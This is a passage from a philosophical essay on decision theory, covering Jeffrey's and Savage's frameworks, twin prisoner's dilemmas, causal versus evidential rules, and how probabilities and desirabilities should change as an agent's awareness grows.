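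She may even learn that the program won't stop soon, because a logical inductor can learn not to expect such programs to stop for a very long time. But this doesn't help, since her utility doesn't depend on how long she waits.

Demski defends the agent's beliefs as perfectly coherent and compares them to a belief in nonstandard numbers. A consistent theory of arithmetic can be true of a number system that contains extra numbers, each greater than all of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent's hope would come true in a world where the program stopped after such a number of steps. This is the same kind of world as one in which she presses the button at some time but not on any particular day.

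We could try to prevent this by requiring her probability for "the program never stops" to approach 1 the longer she sees it run. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a general condition of this kind, under which an agent who checks more and more instances of a universal claim and finds them all true should become certain of the claim. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences can both satisfy this condition and be coherent in the limit. Demski and Will Sawin proved a related impossibility result in 2013. A better algorithm therefore can't solve the problem for every such claim, but an agent can still have sensible beliefs about a particular one, as in Demski's first example.

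Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction can deal with uncomputable utilities, and thinks Demski hasn't met the burden of proof. This seems fair, since Demski's post contains no theorem about how well an agent would choose if it used logical induction to estimate its utility, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't a decision-making algorithm.

Demski acknowledges that the builders of a system that put off pressing the button forever might strongly object, even if its beliefs were coherent. He counts this as a problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want, and hoped to find a way to give the system feedback that would prevent the mistake. In a later exchange with Kosoy, he suggested that if people who looked at the system's behaviour would tell it to press the button now, it should learn from their judgment, even though neither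 they nor the system could prove that it would otherwise wait forever.

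## Whether the agent's own acts and impossible gambles belong among the objects of preference

Demski's agent assigns probabilities to her own future presses of the button, which Jeffrey's theory allows but Savage's doesn't. Unlike Jeffrey's theory, Savage's also requires her to rank acts she considers impossible.

### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends Jeffrey on both points. It starts from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world and subject to the same laws as everything else, and proposes two requirements for a decision theory. Richness requires the theory to include every proposition the agent can entertain, such as "I will pick up the pen" or "I will be 70% confident of rain at noon". Austerity requires it to include only events she considers possible.

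Savage's theory isn't rich, because "I choose this act" is not an event and has no probability. A reader of the post replied that we can stretch Savage's definition of a state to include the agent's acts, since a state doesn't have to be a state of the outside world. But Savage's acts assign a consequence to every state. If a state includes "Ann drives to work", the act of taking the bus must assign a consequence to that state, even though Ann doesn't take the bus in it.

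*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* calls an act incoherent if it assigns any state a consequence that contradicts that state's description. It considers three ways of dealing with such acts and finds that each limits what we can learn about beliefs from choices. In *States and Eventualities*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2018) argue that we should think of a state as an "eventuality", which we implicitly assume to be independent of how we observe the agent's preferences. This suggests that we can't achieve richness just by adding the agent's choices to the states.

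Savage's theory also requires preferences over a wide range of objects, including gambles the agent may think impossible. If nuclear war and an alien invasion are both possible consequences, the agent has to rank an act that leads to war if it rains and to an invasion if it doesn't. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* cites Bolker's objection that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they think can't happen.

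Jeffrey's agent does have to rank some propositions that resemble these acts. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of war is 0.001 whatever the weather. War is worth −1,000 to her and peace 0. (These numbers are invented.) Savage's act "war if it rains, peace if it doesn't" is worth 0.3 × (−1,000) = −300. In Jeffrey's theory, the closest proposition is "it rains and there is war, or it doesn't rain and there is peace". Its probability is 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.999 = 0.6996, so its desirability is

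0.0003 × (−1,000) / 0.6996 = −0.43.

This is slightly better than the −1 she expects anyway. The proposition excludes 70% of the probability of war but only 30% of the probability of peace, so she would be pleased to learn it was true. Savage's act would horrify her, because it requires the rain to cause a war. Austerity lets her consider the coincidence without imagining the causal connection.

### What the impossible gambles are for

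Savage could reply that nobody has to believe in these acts. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage's admission that a single decision about how to live is an "extreme idealization", which he discussed "tongue in cheek". In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage admitted that his consequences weren't ultimate and doubted that an ultimate analysis existed. In the same spirit, we could treat the act that makes war depend on rain as a thought experiment. If the agent would rather have war if it rains than war if it doesn't, she considers rain less likely than no rain.

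Savage derives unique probabilities partly from rankings of impossible acts, but he doesn't need preferences about wars to do so. As Gaifman and Liu point out, consequences play only a minor role in measuring probabilities. A ten-pound bet on rain works just as well as one involving war, provided that ten pounds are worth the same in any weather. He needs the more fantastic acts to compare all the consequences with each other.

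Gaifman and Liu's theory avoids most of these acts. It still lets us combine any two acts by following one if an event occurs and the other if it doesn't. For example, the traveller has to rank "take the plane if the flight leaves, and the train if it doesn't" even if she must choose before she knows whether the flight will leave. However, this is much easier to imagine than arriving on a cancelled flight, because each consequence is possible in the state where it occurs. If finite gambles are all we need, their theory seems a better defence of Savage's approach than appealing to idealization.

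Modica questions a different assumption, that a constant act is exactly as good as its consequence. An agent may suspect that her list of states leaves something out, so in his theory good consequences are better than their constant acts and bad ones are worse. If a consequence is 10 units better than a neutral one, its constant act might be only 9 units better. The ratio, 0.9, partly measures how much she trusts her own description of the problem. Modica's agent is more realistic about her own limits, but she still has to rank the constant acts.

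### The twins

The main objection to Jeffrey is that good news isn't always a reason to act. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Suppose Ann and Beth each have to choose whether to act nice or nasty. They care only about their own payoffs, which are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Beth acts nice | Beth acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Ann acts nice | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Ann acts nasty | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

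The twins think alike, so Ann expects Beth to make the same choice as she does. If she puts the probability of this at 90% whatever she chooses, the desirability of acting nice is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5,

and that of acting nasty is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

Under evidential decision theory, Ann should choose the act with the greatest desirability, which is acting nice. But her choice has no influence on Beth's. Acting nice is only a sign that Beth will probably act nice too. Ann gets 2 more by acting nasty if Beth acts nice, and 1 more if Beth acts nasty. Under causal decision theory, Ann should consider only what her act would bring about, so she should act nasty.

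The twins don't have to be very similar for this conflict to arise. If *m* is the probability that they make the same choice, acting nice is worth 5*m* and acting nasty is worth 7 − 6*m*. The evidential rule therefore recommends acting nice whenever *m* is greater than 7/11, or about 64%.

Broome thinks such cases are common. For example, someone who cares only about her own interests may be deciding whether to join a union. If she doesn't join, she will save the dues and still get the benefits the union wins. But if she is much like other people, her joining is a sign that many others will join.

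A government deciding whether to expand the money supply can face the same problem. If people don't expect an expansion, expanding increases employment, while not expanding changes nothing. If they do expect it, expanding causes inflation, while not expanding causes a depression. The government does better by expanding in either case. But if people usually predict its policy correctly, expanding is a sign of inflation and not expanding is a sign that nothing will change. The evidential rule therefore recommends not expanding. According to Broome, however, most economists who have studied the problem conclude that the government should expand.

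Savage's theory avoids this mistake by using states whose probabilities don't depend on the act. If *p* is the probability that Beth acts nice, acting nice is worth 5*p* to Ann and acting nasty is worth 6*p* + 1, which is always greater. A follower of Savage could also refuse to apply the theory to games.

### Value and decision

Broome accepts that the twin dilemma counts against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of value. Ann ought to act nasty, yet there is a natural sense in which it would be better for her if she acted nice. If she learned that she was going to act nice, she would be right to be pleased, because Beth would probably do the same. Broome considers it an advantage of Jeffrey's theory over causal decision theory that only Jeffrey's recognizes this sense of "better".

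Broome also applies the value sense of preference to Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. In this sense, both twins prefer that Ann acts nice, so society should prefer it too, which seems right. Broome couldn't find an equally useful interpretation in terms of decisions. Savage's theory would need states that are the same for both twins, and the twins would then have preferences about their joint acts. They could no longer rank "Ann acts nasty" on its own.

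This reply limits what desirability is for. Broome agrees that the purpose of valuing things is ultimately to provide reasons for decisions, though perhaps indirectly. A government calculating how good various policies would be for people may be right to use a sense of "good" that doesn't tell those people what to do. But Ann has to decide, and acting nice is better for her only in the sense that she does better on average in the worlds where she does it. Whatever Beth does, acting nice makes Ann worse off, so we still need a rule for choosing.

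### Causal rules for propositions

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes a framework for representing an agent's beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing between acts. It argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is compatible with more than one such rule, so one can accept it without the evidential rule that Jeffrey originally combined with it.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms shows how to do this. We divide the propositions in Jeffrey's algebra in two ways, into the acts available to the agent and into states that she can't influence. Together, an act and a state have to determine the payoff. If the states are K₁, …, Kₙ, the causal value of an act A is

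P(K₁)·U(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ)·U(A and Kₙ).

Jeffrey's formula is the same except that it uses P(K | A) in place of P(K). In the twin dilemma, the states are Beth's possible acts. If Ann thinks Beth is equally likely to act nice or nasty, acting nice is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 and acting nasty is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4. Skyrms says that deciding which propositions count as states requires causal judgment.

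In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce treats both rules as special cases of one theory. Let P_C(X) be the agent's probability for X on the supposition that C is true. Joyce requires P_C to be a probability measure with P_C(C) = 1 and P_C(X) ≥ P(X and C). The value of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them on the supposition that she performs it.

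The rules differ in what it means to suppose something. On the evidential rule, Ann supposes that she acts nice as if she had learned it, so the probability that Beth acts nice rises to 0.9. On the causal rule, she supposes that she makes it true, so the probability stays at ½. Both rules give the same value to "we both act nice". Joyce concludes that the rules differ only about the point of view from which an agent should evaluate her acts, not about value. This seems right, and it explains why the twin dilemma is an objection to Jeffrey's rule but not to assigning desirabilities to propositions.

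Joyce's theorem builds on Bolker's because other foundations for causal decision theory bring back impossible prospects. The philosopher Brad Armendt used a theory by Peter Fishburn in which acts have utilities on the supposition that various conditions hold. Armendt compared the value of an act with its value on the supposition that the agent performs it. For Ann, the value of acting nice rises from 2.5 to 4.5 on that supposition, and the value of acting nasty falls from 4 to 1.6. These changes show that her acts are evidence about something she can't influence.

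But Fishburn's theory assumes that for any two events, there is an act that the agent would prefer to perform given the first rather than the second. Let the first event be that an asteroid destroys all life in the next five minutes, and the second that everyone enjoys a thousand years of peace and happiness. As Joyce points out, there is no act that would make up for the difference. Bolker's theorem doesn't require any assumption like this.

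Bradley's conditional prospects offer another way to express causal value. Ann can think of acting nasty as the prospect "7 if Beth acts nice, and 1 if she doesn't". Bradley's formula gives this prospect a desirability of 7*p* + (1 − *p*), the same value as in Savage's theory. However, the prospect has to include the right causal information, and calling it a conditional doesn't guarantee that it does.

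These causal rules all give up what Jeffrey considered the main virtue of his theory, that it used no gambles or other causal notions. Some also require the agent to suppose things she is certain won't happen. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends Jeffrey's framework by arguing that even with such rules, it is more austere than Savage's, which demands preferences about obviously impossible acts before anyone has chosen a rule.

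### Jeffrey's repair

Jeffrey later tried to solve the problem without adding causal notions. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that an agent should choose an act she could ratify, one that still looks at least as good as any other after she has decided on it but before she acts. She has to distinguish her decision from what she finally does, because something could still make her act differently.

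Suppose Ann decides to act nice and is then 90% confident that Beth will act nice too. If this confidence depends only on Ann's decision, acting nice is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nasty at the last moment is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, so she can't ratify her decision. If she decides to act nasty, acting nasty is worth 1.6 and acting nice only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. She can ratify that decision, so Jeffrey's revised rule agrees with the causal one.

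The repair works only if the evidence about Beth comes from Ann's decision. Suppose the twins are so similar that they also change their minds at the same moments, and Ann's final act still matches Beth's with 90% probability, whatever Ann decided. Acting nice then has a value of 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6, as before, so Ann can ratify only acting nice. But her act still doesn't influence Beth's, so the causal rule recommends acting nasty. The repair is therefore not a general substitute for causal judgment.

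### Whether a deliberating agent has probabilities for her own acts

Richness allows Ann to assign a probability to "I will act nice" while she is still deciding. Philosophers including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that a deliberating agent can't or shouldn't assign such probabilities.

One reason not to assign probabilities to an agent's own acts is that we can't measure them with bets. Suppose we offer Ann 3 units if she acts nice. She now gets 8 or 3 by acting nice, depending on Beth, and 7 or 1 by acting nasty. She will take the bet and act nice even if she was sure beforehand that she would act nasty, so the bet changes her act and we learn nothing about her earlier opinion.

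Decision theorists call it moral hazard when people can influence the events they bet on. They usually consider this incompatible with Savage's framework, but Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the two need not conflict as far as observable choices are concerned. If so, choices that fit Savage's postulates don't show that the person making them has no influence over the events.

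The argument about bets is strong if probabilities only summarize an agent's choices. But if probabilities are states of mind, Ann may be 80% confident that she will act nasty even though no bet could measure her confidence.

Another reason to deny that an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts is that deciding requires her to regard her options as open. If she is already certain what she will do, there seems to be nothing left to decide. But this excludes only probabilities of 0 and 1, since someone can think she will probably take the bus and still be deciding whether to walk.

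People need beliefs about some of their own acts. In Dietrich and List's example, a man fighting an addiction stays out of a bar because he expects he would drink once inside. Savage's method of choosing a complete plan doesn't help him, because the best plan may be "go in and don't drink", which he doesn't expect to follow. The dispute is therefore mainly about acts the agent is choosing between now.

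The evidential rule makes almost no use of Ann's probabilities for those acts. Her values of 4.5 and 1.6 depend only on what she would learn about Beth from each act, so they are the same whether she thinks she has a 10% or a 60% chance of acting nice. The causal rule uses her probability for what Beth will do, which depends on what she expects to do herself. If Ann thinks she is equally likely to act nice or nasty, she thinks the same of Beth. If she is sure she will act nasty, her probability that Beth acts nice falls to 0.1.

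In the twin dilemma, the agent's confidence about her own choice doesn't affect the causal advice, but it can elsewhere. Suppose Ann wants to avoid Beth and has to choose between two beaches, and there is a 90% probability that Beth goes to the same beach as Ann. If Ann is 80% confident that she will go to the north beach, the probability that Beth goes there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so Ann should go south. But once she is confident that she will go south, she should go north. This may be a reason for her not to predict her choice while she is making it, but then she has to estimate where Beth will go without using the best evidence she has.

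Another difficulty is that once the agent is certain she will do A, A is only as desirable as the necessary proposition T, so deciding on her favourite option seems to make her indifferent to it.

Jeffrey replied that we should distinguish the agent's desires before she became certain she would perform A from her desires afterwards. She can then say that A was good news, because her situation is better now than it was. Joyce accepts this but thinks it isn't enough. Someone who has chosen A should still be able to judge that B would have been better than C, and may need this judgment to explain her choice. Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow this judgment, because it doesn't distinguish between acts she is sure she won't perform.

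A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends austerity by arguing that many such judgments are really about future choices. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and learns after each choice what was in both. When she says "I should have entered room B", she may be working out which room to enter next time. This explains the example well, but it doesn't fit someone explaining a choice she will never face again.

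Joyce prefers to use Rényi–Popper measures, which define conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability zero. Ann could then be certain that she will act nasty and still have a definite view of what to expect if she acts nice. But this means giving up strict austerity, which would remove "I act nice" from her ranking as soon as she was certain that she wouldn't.

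## How probabilities and desirabilities should change when new propositions come into view

The changes of belief discussed so far mostly involve propositions the agent could already entertain, as when she hears a weather forecast. In awareness growth, she comes to entertain a new proposition. For example, a swimmer who has never heard of rip currents has to acquire the idea before she can learn that there is one off the beach.

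In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming because the idea was beyond the science of their time. Someone choosing a career may be unaware of its effects on her health simply because she hasn't thought of them, much as a property may not be salient to Dietrich and List's agent.

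Being unaware of something differs from being certain that it is false. A swimmer who is certain that there is no rip current doesn't care what would happen if there were one, but she does care what will happen if there isn't. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, mentions a test by the economist Burkhard Schipper, which classifies a person as unaware of an event if her preferences don't depend on what happens when the event occurs or on what happens when it doesn't.

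Awareness can grow by refinement or by expansion. In a refinement, the agent splits a possibility she had already considered, as when the swimmer divides "I swim" into swimming with a rip current and swimming without one. In an expansion, she adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones, as when the picnic guest first thinks the picnic must be in Alder Park or Buckeye Park and then realizes that it could be in Cedar Park. Either way, she keeps her old propositions. Cases in which people abandon their old concepts are harder.

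The usual rule for learning is conditioning. When an agent learns E, her new probability for any proposition X should be

P(X and E) / P(E).

Suppose the guest gives Alder a probability of 0.75 and Buckeye 0.25, so "Alder or Buckeye" has probability 1. Substituting it for X gives P(E) / P(E) = 1 for any E. But once she takes Cedar seriously, the probability of "Alder or Buckeye" must fall below 1. Neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's generalization of it, which lets an agent learn that something is more or less probable than she thought, can lower it.

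Conditioning doesn't determine how the swimmer should change her probabilities, because she has no earlier probability for a rip current and hasn't learned that any of her old propositions is true.

### Keeping the old ratios

Conditioning changes as little as possible. It raises the probability of E to 1 but leaves all probabilities given E as they were, so two propositions that each entail E keep the same ratio. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same idea to awareness growth. If P is the agent's probability measure before her awareness grows and P⁺ is her measure afterwards, then

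P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

for incompatible propositions A and B that she had already considered and given positive probability.

The guest considered Alder three times as likely as Buckeye. If she now gives Cedar a probability of 0.6, she has to divide the remaining 0.4 into 0.3 for Alder and 0.1 for Buckeye. If she later learned that the picnic wasn't in Cedar, conditioning would take her back to 0.75 and 0.25, which explains the word "reverse". The formula doesn't determine how much probability Cedar should get.

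The formula can't apply to every pair of propositions. The probabilities of "Alder" and "not Alder" always add up to 1, so if their ratio stayed at 3 to 1, Alder would stay at 0.75. Buckeye would then have to stay at 0.25, leaving nothing for Cedar. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, therefore restrict the formula to basic propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or".

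The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced and named the rule. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) starts from acts and consequences and constructs the states from them. A state specifies which consequence each act would have. Suppose the guest can take the bus or cycle, and either could get her to the picnic on time or late. There are then 2² = 4 states, one of which is that the bus would get her there on time and cycling would get her there late.

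Her awareness can grow in three ways in this model. If she discovers a new act, such as taking a taxi, each old state splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. If she discovers a new consequence, such as not arriving at all, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. She can also discover a new link between a known act and a known consequence. If she had thought cycling could never make her late, she would have started with only two states, and learning otherwise would add two more.

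Karni and Vierø let the consequences of acts be lotteries with known chances, which they use to measure utility. Their axiom of invariant risk preferences requires the agent to keep ranking lotteries over familiar consequences as before. They also require her preferences between acts, conditional on the old states, to stay the same. From assumptions like these, they derive that the old states keep their probability ratios. If the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the five new ones get 0.1 in total, the old probabilities should fall to 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09.

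### Desirabilities after an expansion

Most of this literature is about probabilities, and Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's basic values as given. Richard Bradley goes further by extending reverse Bayesianism to propositions in general. According to *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020), Bradley's advice for expansions is to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences".

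We can check what this means for desirabilities in the guest's case:

| Park | Probability before | Probability after | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.75 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Buckeye | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Cedar | not considered | 0.6 | −6 |

As long as Alder stays three times as likely as Buckeye, "Alder or Buckeye" is still worth 9, so these old desirabilities can stay the same.

But she can't conserve every preference. At first, "not Buckeye" meant Alder and was worth 10, so she would rather have heard "not Buckeye" than "Buckeye". Now "not Buckeye" is worth (0.3 × 10 − 0.6 × 6) / 0.9, or about −0.67, because it probably means Cedar. She would now rather hear "Buckeye", which is still worth 6. This reversal is reasonable, so we have to read Bradley's advice as applying to the old possibilities and their disjunctions, not to negations that now include new possibilities.

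The desirability of the necessary proposition T also changes, from 9 to 0. If we follow Jeffrey's convention and keep T at 0, Alder goes from 1 to 10 and Buckeye from −3 to 6. Buckeye changes from bad news to good news, even though the guest likes the park no better than before.

A further difficulty is that, by Bolker's uniqueness theorem, the agent's later preferences fit more than one set of probabilities. They fit the probabilities in the table, but with different desirabilities they also fit 0.45 for Alder, 0.13 for Buckeye and 0.42 for Cedar. The second set makes Alder about 3.5 times as likely as Buckeye, so we couldn't tell from her preferences among propositions alone whether she had kept the ratio at 3. Karni and Vierø avoid this problem because their agent also has preferences between lotteries and acts.

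Dietrich proves a theorem about changing awareness in Savage's framework, without assuming lotteries with known chances. In each context, he gives the agent a separate set of states and a separate set of consequences. Both sets can be incomplete or too coarse. For example, someone deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island might not think of a tsunami, or might think of one without asking which direction it would come from.

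From six axioms, Dietrich derives that the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules when the context changes:

- The utilities of consequences that she still conceives in the same way change by an increasing affine transformation, from U to *a*U + *b* with *a* positive.
- The probabilities of events that she still conceives in the same way change in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism.
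- Enough probabilities never change at all, as if they represented objective chances.

If awareness never changes, the axioms reduce to Savage's and the theorem reduces to his.

Dietrich shows that we can't always choose the zero and unit of each context's utility scale so that utilities stay fixed across all contexts, even though they change only by affine transformations. In Karni and Vierø's result, by contrast, only the probabilities change. Dietrich's first rule covers only consequences that survive unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a consequence that the agent has just split.

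### Splitting a proposition that already has a desirability

Suppose "I swim" (A) has a desirability of 6 for the swimmer. She then hears of rip currents and comes to consider the proposition C, "there is a rip current". She gives C a probability of 0.2 given that she swims, and "I swim and there is a rip current" a desirability of 1. By Jeffrey's rule,

U(A) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × U(A and not C).

If U(A) stays at 6, a swim without a rip current must be worth (6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 7.25. If she instead values a swim without a rip current at 6, U(A) must fall to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5. Values in between are also consistent with the rule. If staying on the beach is worth 5.5, she should swim in the first case but not in the second.

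Bradley's treatment of refinement supports 7.25. He argues that finding one's propositions too coarse is no reason to change one's attitude to them. He concludes that their probabilities should stay the same, but his argument seems to apply equally to their desirabilities.

Whether this is reasonable depends on where the 6 came from. Suppose she has swum at this beach a hundred times, and a current she couldn't explain spoiled twenty of those swims. The spoiled swims were worth 1 on average and the others 7.25. If 6 is her average over all hundred swims, it already includes the effect of rip currents. The new concept explains a difference she had already felt, so she should leave U(A) at 6.

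But if she has never swum in the sea and arrived at 6 by imagining a calm swim, 6 is the value of a swim without a rip current, so U(A) should fall to 5. Even the experienced swimmer may have to lower U(A) a little, because her hundred swims can't include one in which she drowned.

Jeffrey's theory represents both swimmers in the same way before they hear of rip currents, so it can't determine which of them should change her mind. To settle that, we need to know what each swimmer had implicitly allowed for.

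### When the ratios should change

Mahtani shows that the same problem arises for probabilities. In her example, a visitor staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. The visitor gives "it is the landlord" and "it is Bob" a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also gives "it is a tenant" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

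By reverse Bayesianism, "landlord" and "tenant" should stay equally likely. They still cover all the possibilities, so each stays at 0.5. But "landlord" and "Bob" should also stay equally likely, so "Bob" stays at 0.5 and the other tenant gets a probability of zero. Under reverse Bayesianism, then, the visitor can think of the other tenant only if she is sure that the other tenant isn't the singer.

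It would be more sensible to assign probabilities of, say, 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant. This keeps the ratio between the landlord and Bob but makes a tenant, at 0.6 in total, more likely than the landlord.

Mahtani's second example shows why it is difficult to repair the rule by specifying which ratios to keep. Someone is about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives "heads", "tails" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then realizes that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. She should keep "heads" and "tails" at 0.5 and lower only the probability of "lion", perhaps to 0.4, with 0.1 for "Stonehenge".

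The examples have the same structure: heads corresponds to the landlord, tails to the tenant, and the lion to Bob. But the visitor should keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, while the person with the coin should change the ratio between heads and the lion.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a restricted rule that keeps the ratio between two propositions' probabilities if the new possibilities are irrelevant to comparing them, for example because they are incompatible with both. The rule works for the singer but not for the coin. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the rule keeps those two equally likely. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion each get 0.4, which makes a fair coin more likely to land tails than heads.

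A defender of the rule could reply that the examples differ because the second person knows the coin is fair. That seems right, and it explains why heads should stay at 0.5. But then we have to decide which of a person's beliefs to hold fixed before we can apply the rule, and the rule was supposed to settle that.

Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that she and Bob are tenants and have rights. A first-time visitor to a large shared house would hardly be surprised, but a close friend who had often stayed in the small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference must come from what they were disposed to believe. The two swimmers differ in a similar way, because one was already disposed to expect an occasional bad swim.

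Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample in which the new proposition is itself evidence. Someone is going to a cinema that will show a film in French or German, either a thriller or a comedy. Suppose she considers the two genres equally likely. (The numbers here are invented.) Then she realizes that the language of the film could be easy or difficult. She thinks that the owner of the cinema is simple-minded, so she gives easy language a probability of 0.8. She also associates easy language with thrillers, and gives a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult. Her probability for a thriller is now

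0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The ratio of thrillers to comedies has risen from 1 to 1.5, although she has only split her old possibilities.

She knew about the owner all along, but Steele and Stefánsson deny that she should therefore have expected a thriller from the start, because she lacked a necessary link in the argument until she thought of the difficulty of the language. They also reject as artificial the idea of dividing the change into two steps, a growth in awareness that keeps the ratios and a later change of mind about the film, because nothing happens between the steps that would explain the second one. The division would also make the rule much less useful, since the rule would no longer constrain her final probabilities.

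A weaker rule would require only that an agent's probabilities stay the same given the possibilities she had already considered. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she told him she was working late. He gives an affair a probability of 0.8 and an innocent friendship 0.2. Someone then suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for him. If he gives the party a probability of 0.5, an affair falls to 0.4 and friendship, which includes the party, rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The ratio has changed from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3, which violates reverse Bayesianism. But the weaker rule is satisfied, because the probability of an affair given that there is no party is still 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

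The weaker rule therefore allows for the surprise party example, but it doesn't help with the cinema example. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the rule would require all the old probabilities to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the weaker rule always holds for expansions.

### A proposition for everything else

If the guest had started with a third possibility, "the picnic is somewhere else", thinking of Cedar would only have split that possibility. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that all awareness growth is refinement in this sense. For example, someone is given a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Her propositions must be closed under negation, so they also include "it is something else". When she first hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories"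 and "something else still".

Philosophers call "something else" a catch-all proposition, and many distrust it, asking how anyone could assign a probability to a possibility she can't describe. De Canson replies that this is sometimes easy. If the book came from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A scientist who knows how many successful theories turned out to be false can be confident that the correct theory is one nobody has thought of. Conversely, someone may know exactly what novels and poems are and have no idea which the book is more likely to contain.

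This convincingly answers the claim that catch-alls can never have probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson worry instead that, to understand "none of the above", a person seems to need some idea of the full set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she knows. Their model allows people to have catch-alls but doesn't require them to.

If a person has no catch-all, adding one to our model of her with probability zero wouldn't explain how she comes to take the new possibility seriously, because conditioning can never raise a probability of zero.

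An agent may also have no catch-all to split. Someone convinced that every book is a novel or a collection of poems considers "something else" impossible. De Canson treats this as part of the wider problem that real people don't know all the logical relations between their propositions. That problem also motivated logical induction.

De Canson's view concerns how to represent awareness growth, not which probabilities people should adopt afterwards. In Jeffrey's theory, a catch-all with positive probability also needs a desirability, so the swimmer's problem arises again. Suppose the guest gives "somewhere else" a desirability of 2. She then thinks of Cedar, which is worth −6 to her, and considers it as likely as all the remaining places together. To keep "somewhere else" at 2, she would have to value the remaining places at 10, because ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2. She would then be valuing parks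 she can't name as highly as Alder, her favourite. Unless she has reason to expect them to be that good, she should lower the desirability of "somewhere else".

### When old attitudes lose their authority

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew looks for a rule by asking whether the arguments for conditioning also apply to awareness growth. He considers six and finds that they no longer all support the same conclusion.

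Two of these arguments use the agent's old probabilities to evaluate possible new ones, either by their expected accuracy or by the expected value of the choices they would lead to. If she hasn't learned anything, her old probabilities come out best, so in the case of a refinement she should keep them, as Bradley thinks. The arguments imply nothing about expansions, because her old probabilities don't cover all the possibilities and so can't be used to calculate an expectation.

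Two other arguments require only that her old probabilities be an average of those she might move to. This permits strange behaviour. Suppose she thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or the right. She could plan to lower her probability for the left to 5/12 if she comes to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she comes to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. The average is ½, so the plan meets the requirement. The remaining two arguments place no constraint on her.

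Pettigrew thinks even the requirement to keep one's probabilities after a refinement is too strict. Suppose an agent gives each of "Jan is a liberal", "Jan is a centrist" and "Jan is a conservative" a probability of 1/3, because she knows nothing about how common these views are. She then discovers that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal to 1/2.

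This example is less persuasive than Mahtani's, because it makes her opinion depend on how finely political theorists happen to classify liberals. If someone then divided conservatives into ten kinds, the same reasoning would lead her to conclude that Jan is probably a conservative. In reply to a similar objection, Pettigrew argues that the standard hierarchy of political categories deserves no special respect either, since having one's position recognized as a main category can be a political achievement. He also needs to show only that her response is permissible, not required.

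His explanation is that old probabilities have authority only as long as the person still sees the world through them. Awareness growth can make her reconsider them. New evidence does this less often because she has usually considered beforehand that she might receive it, whereas she cannot consider a specific new possibility before becoming aware of it.

In an expansion, a betting argument gives her a further reason to reconsider. If she assigns probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, she should be willing to place a £1 bet on each view that pays £3 if it is Jan's. While she considers only those three possibilities, she thinks that placing all three bets is certain to break even. Once she realizes that Jan might be a leftist, she can see that she might lose £3 and can't gain anything.

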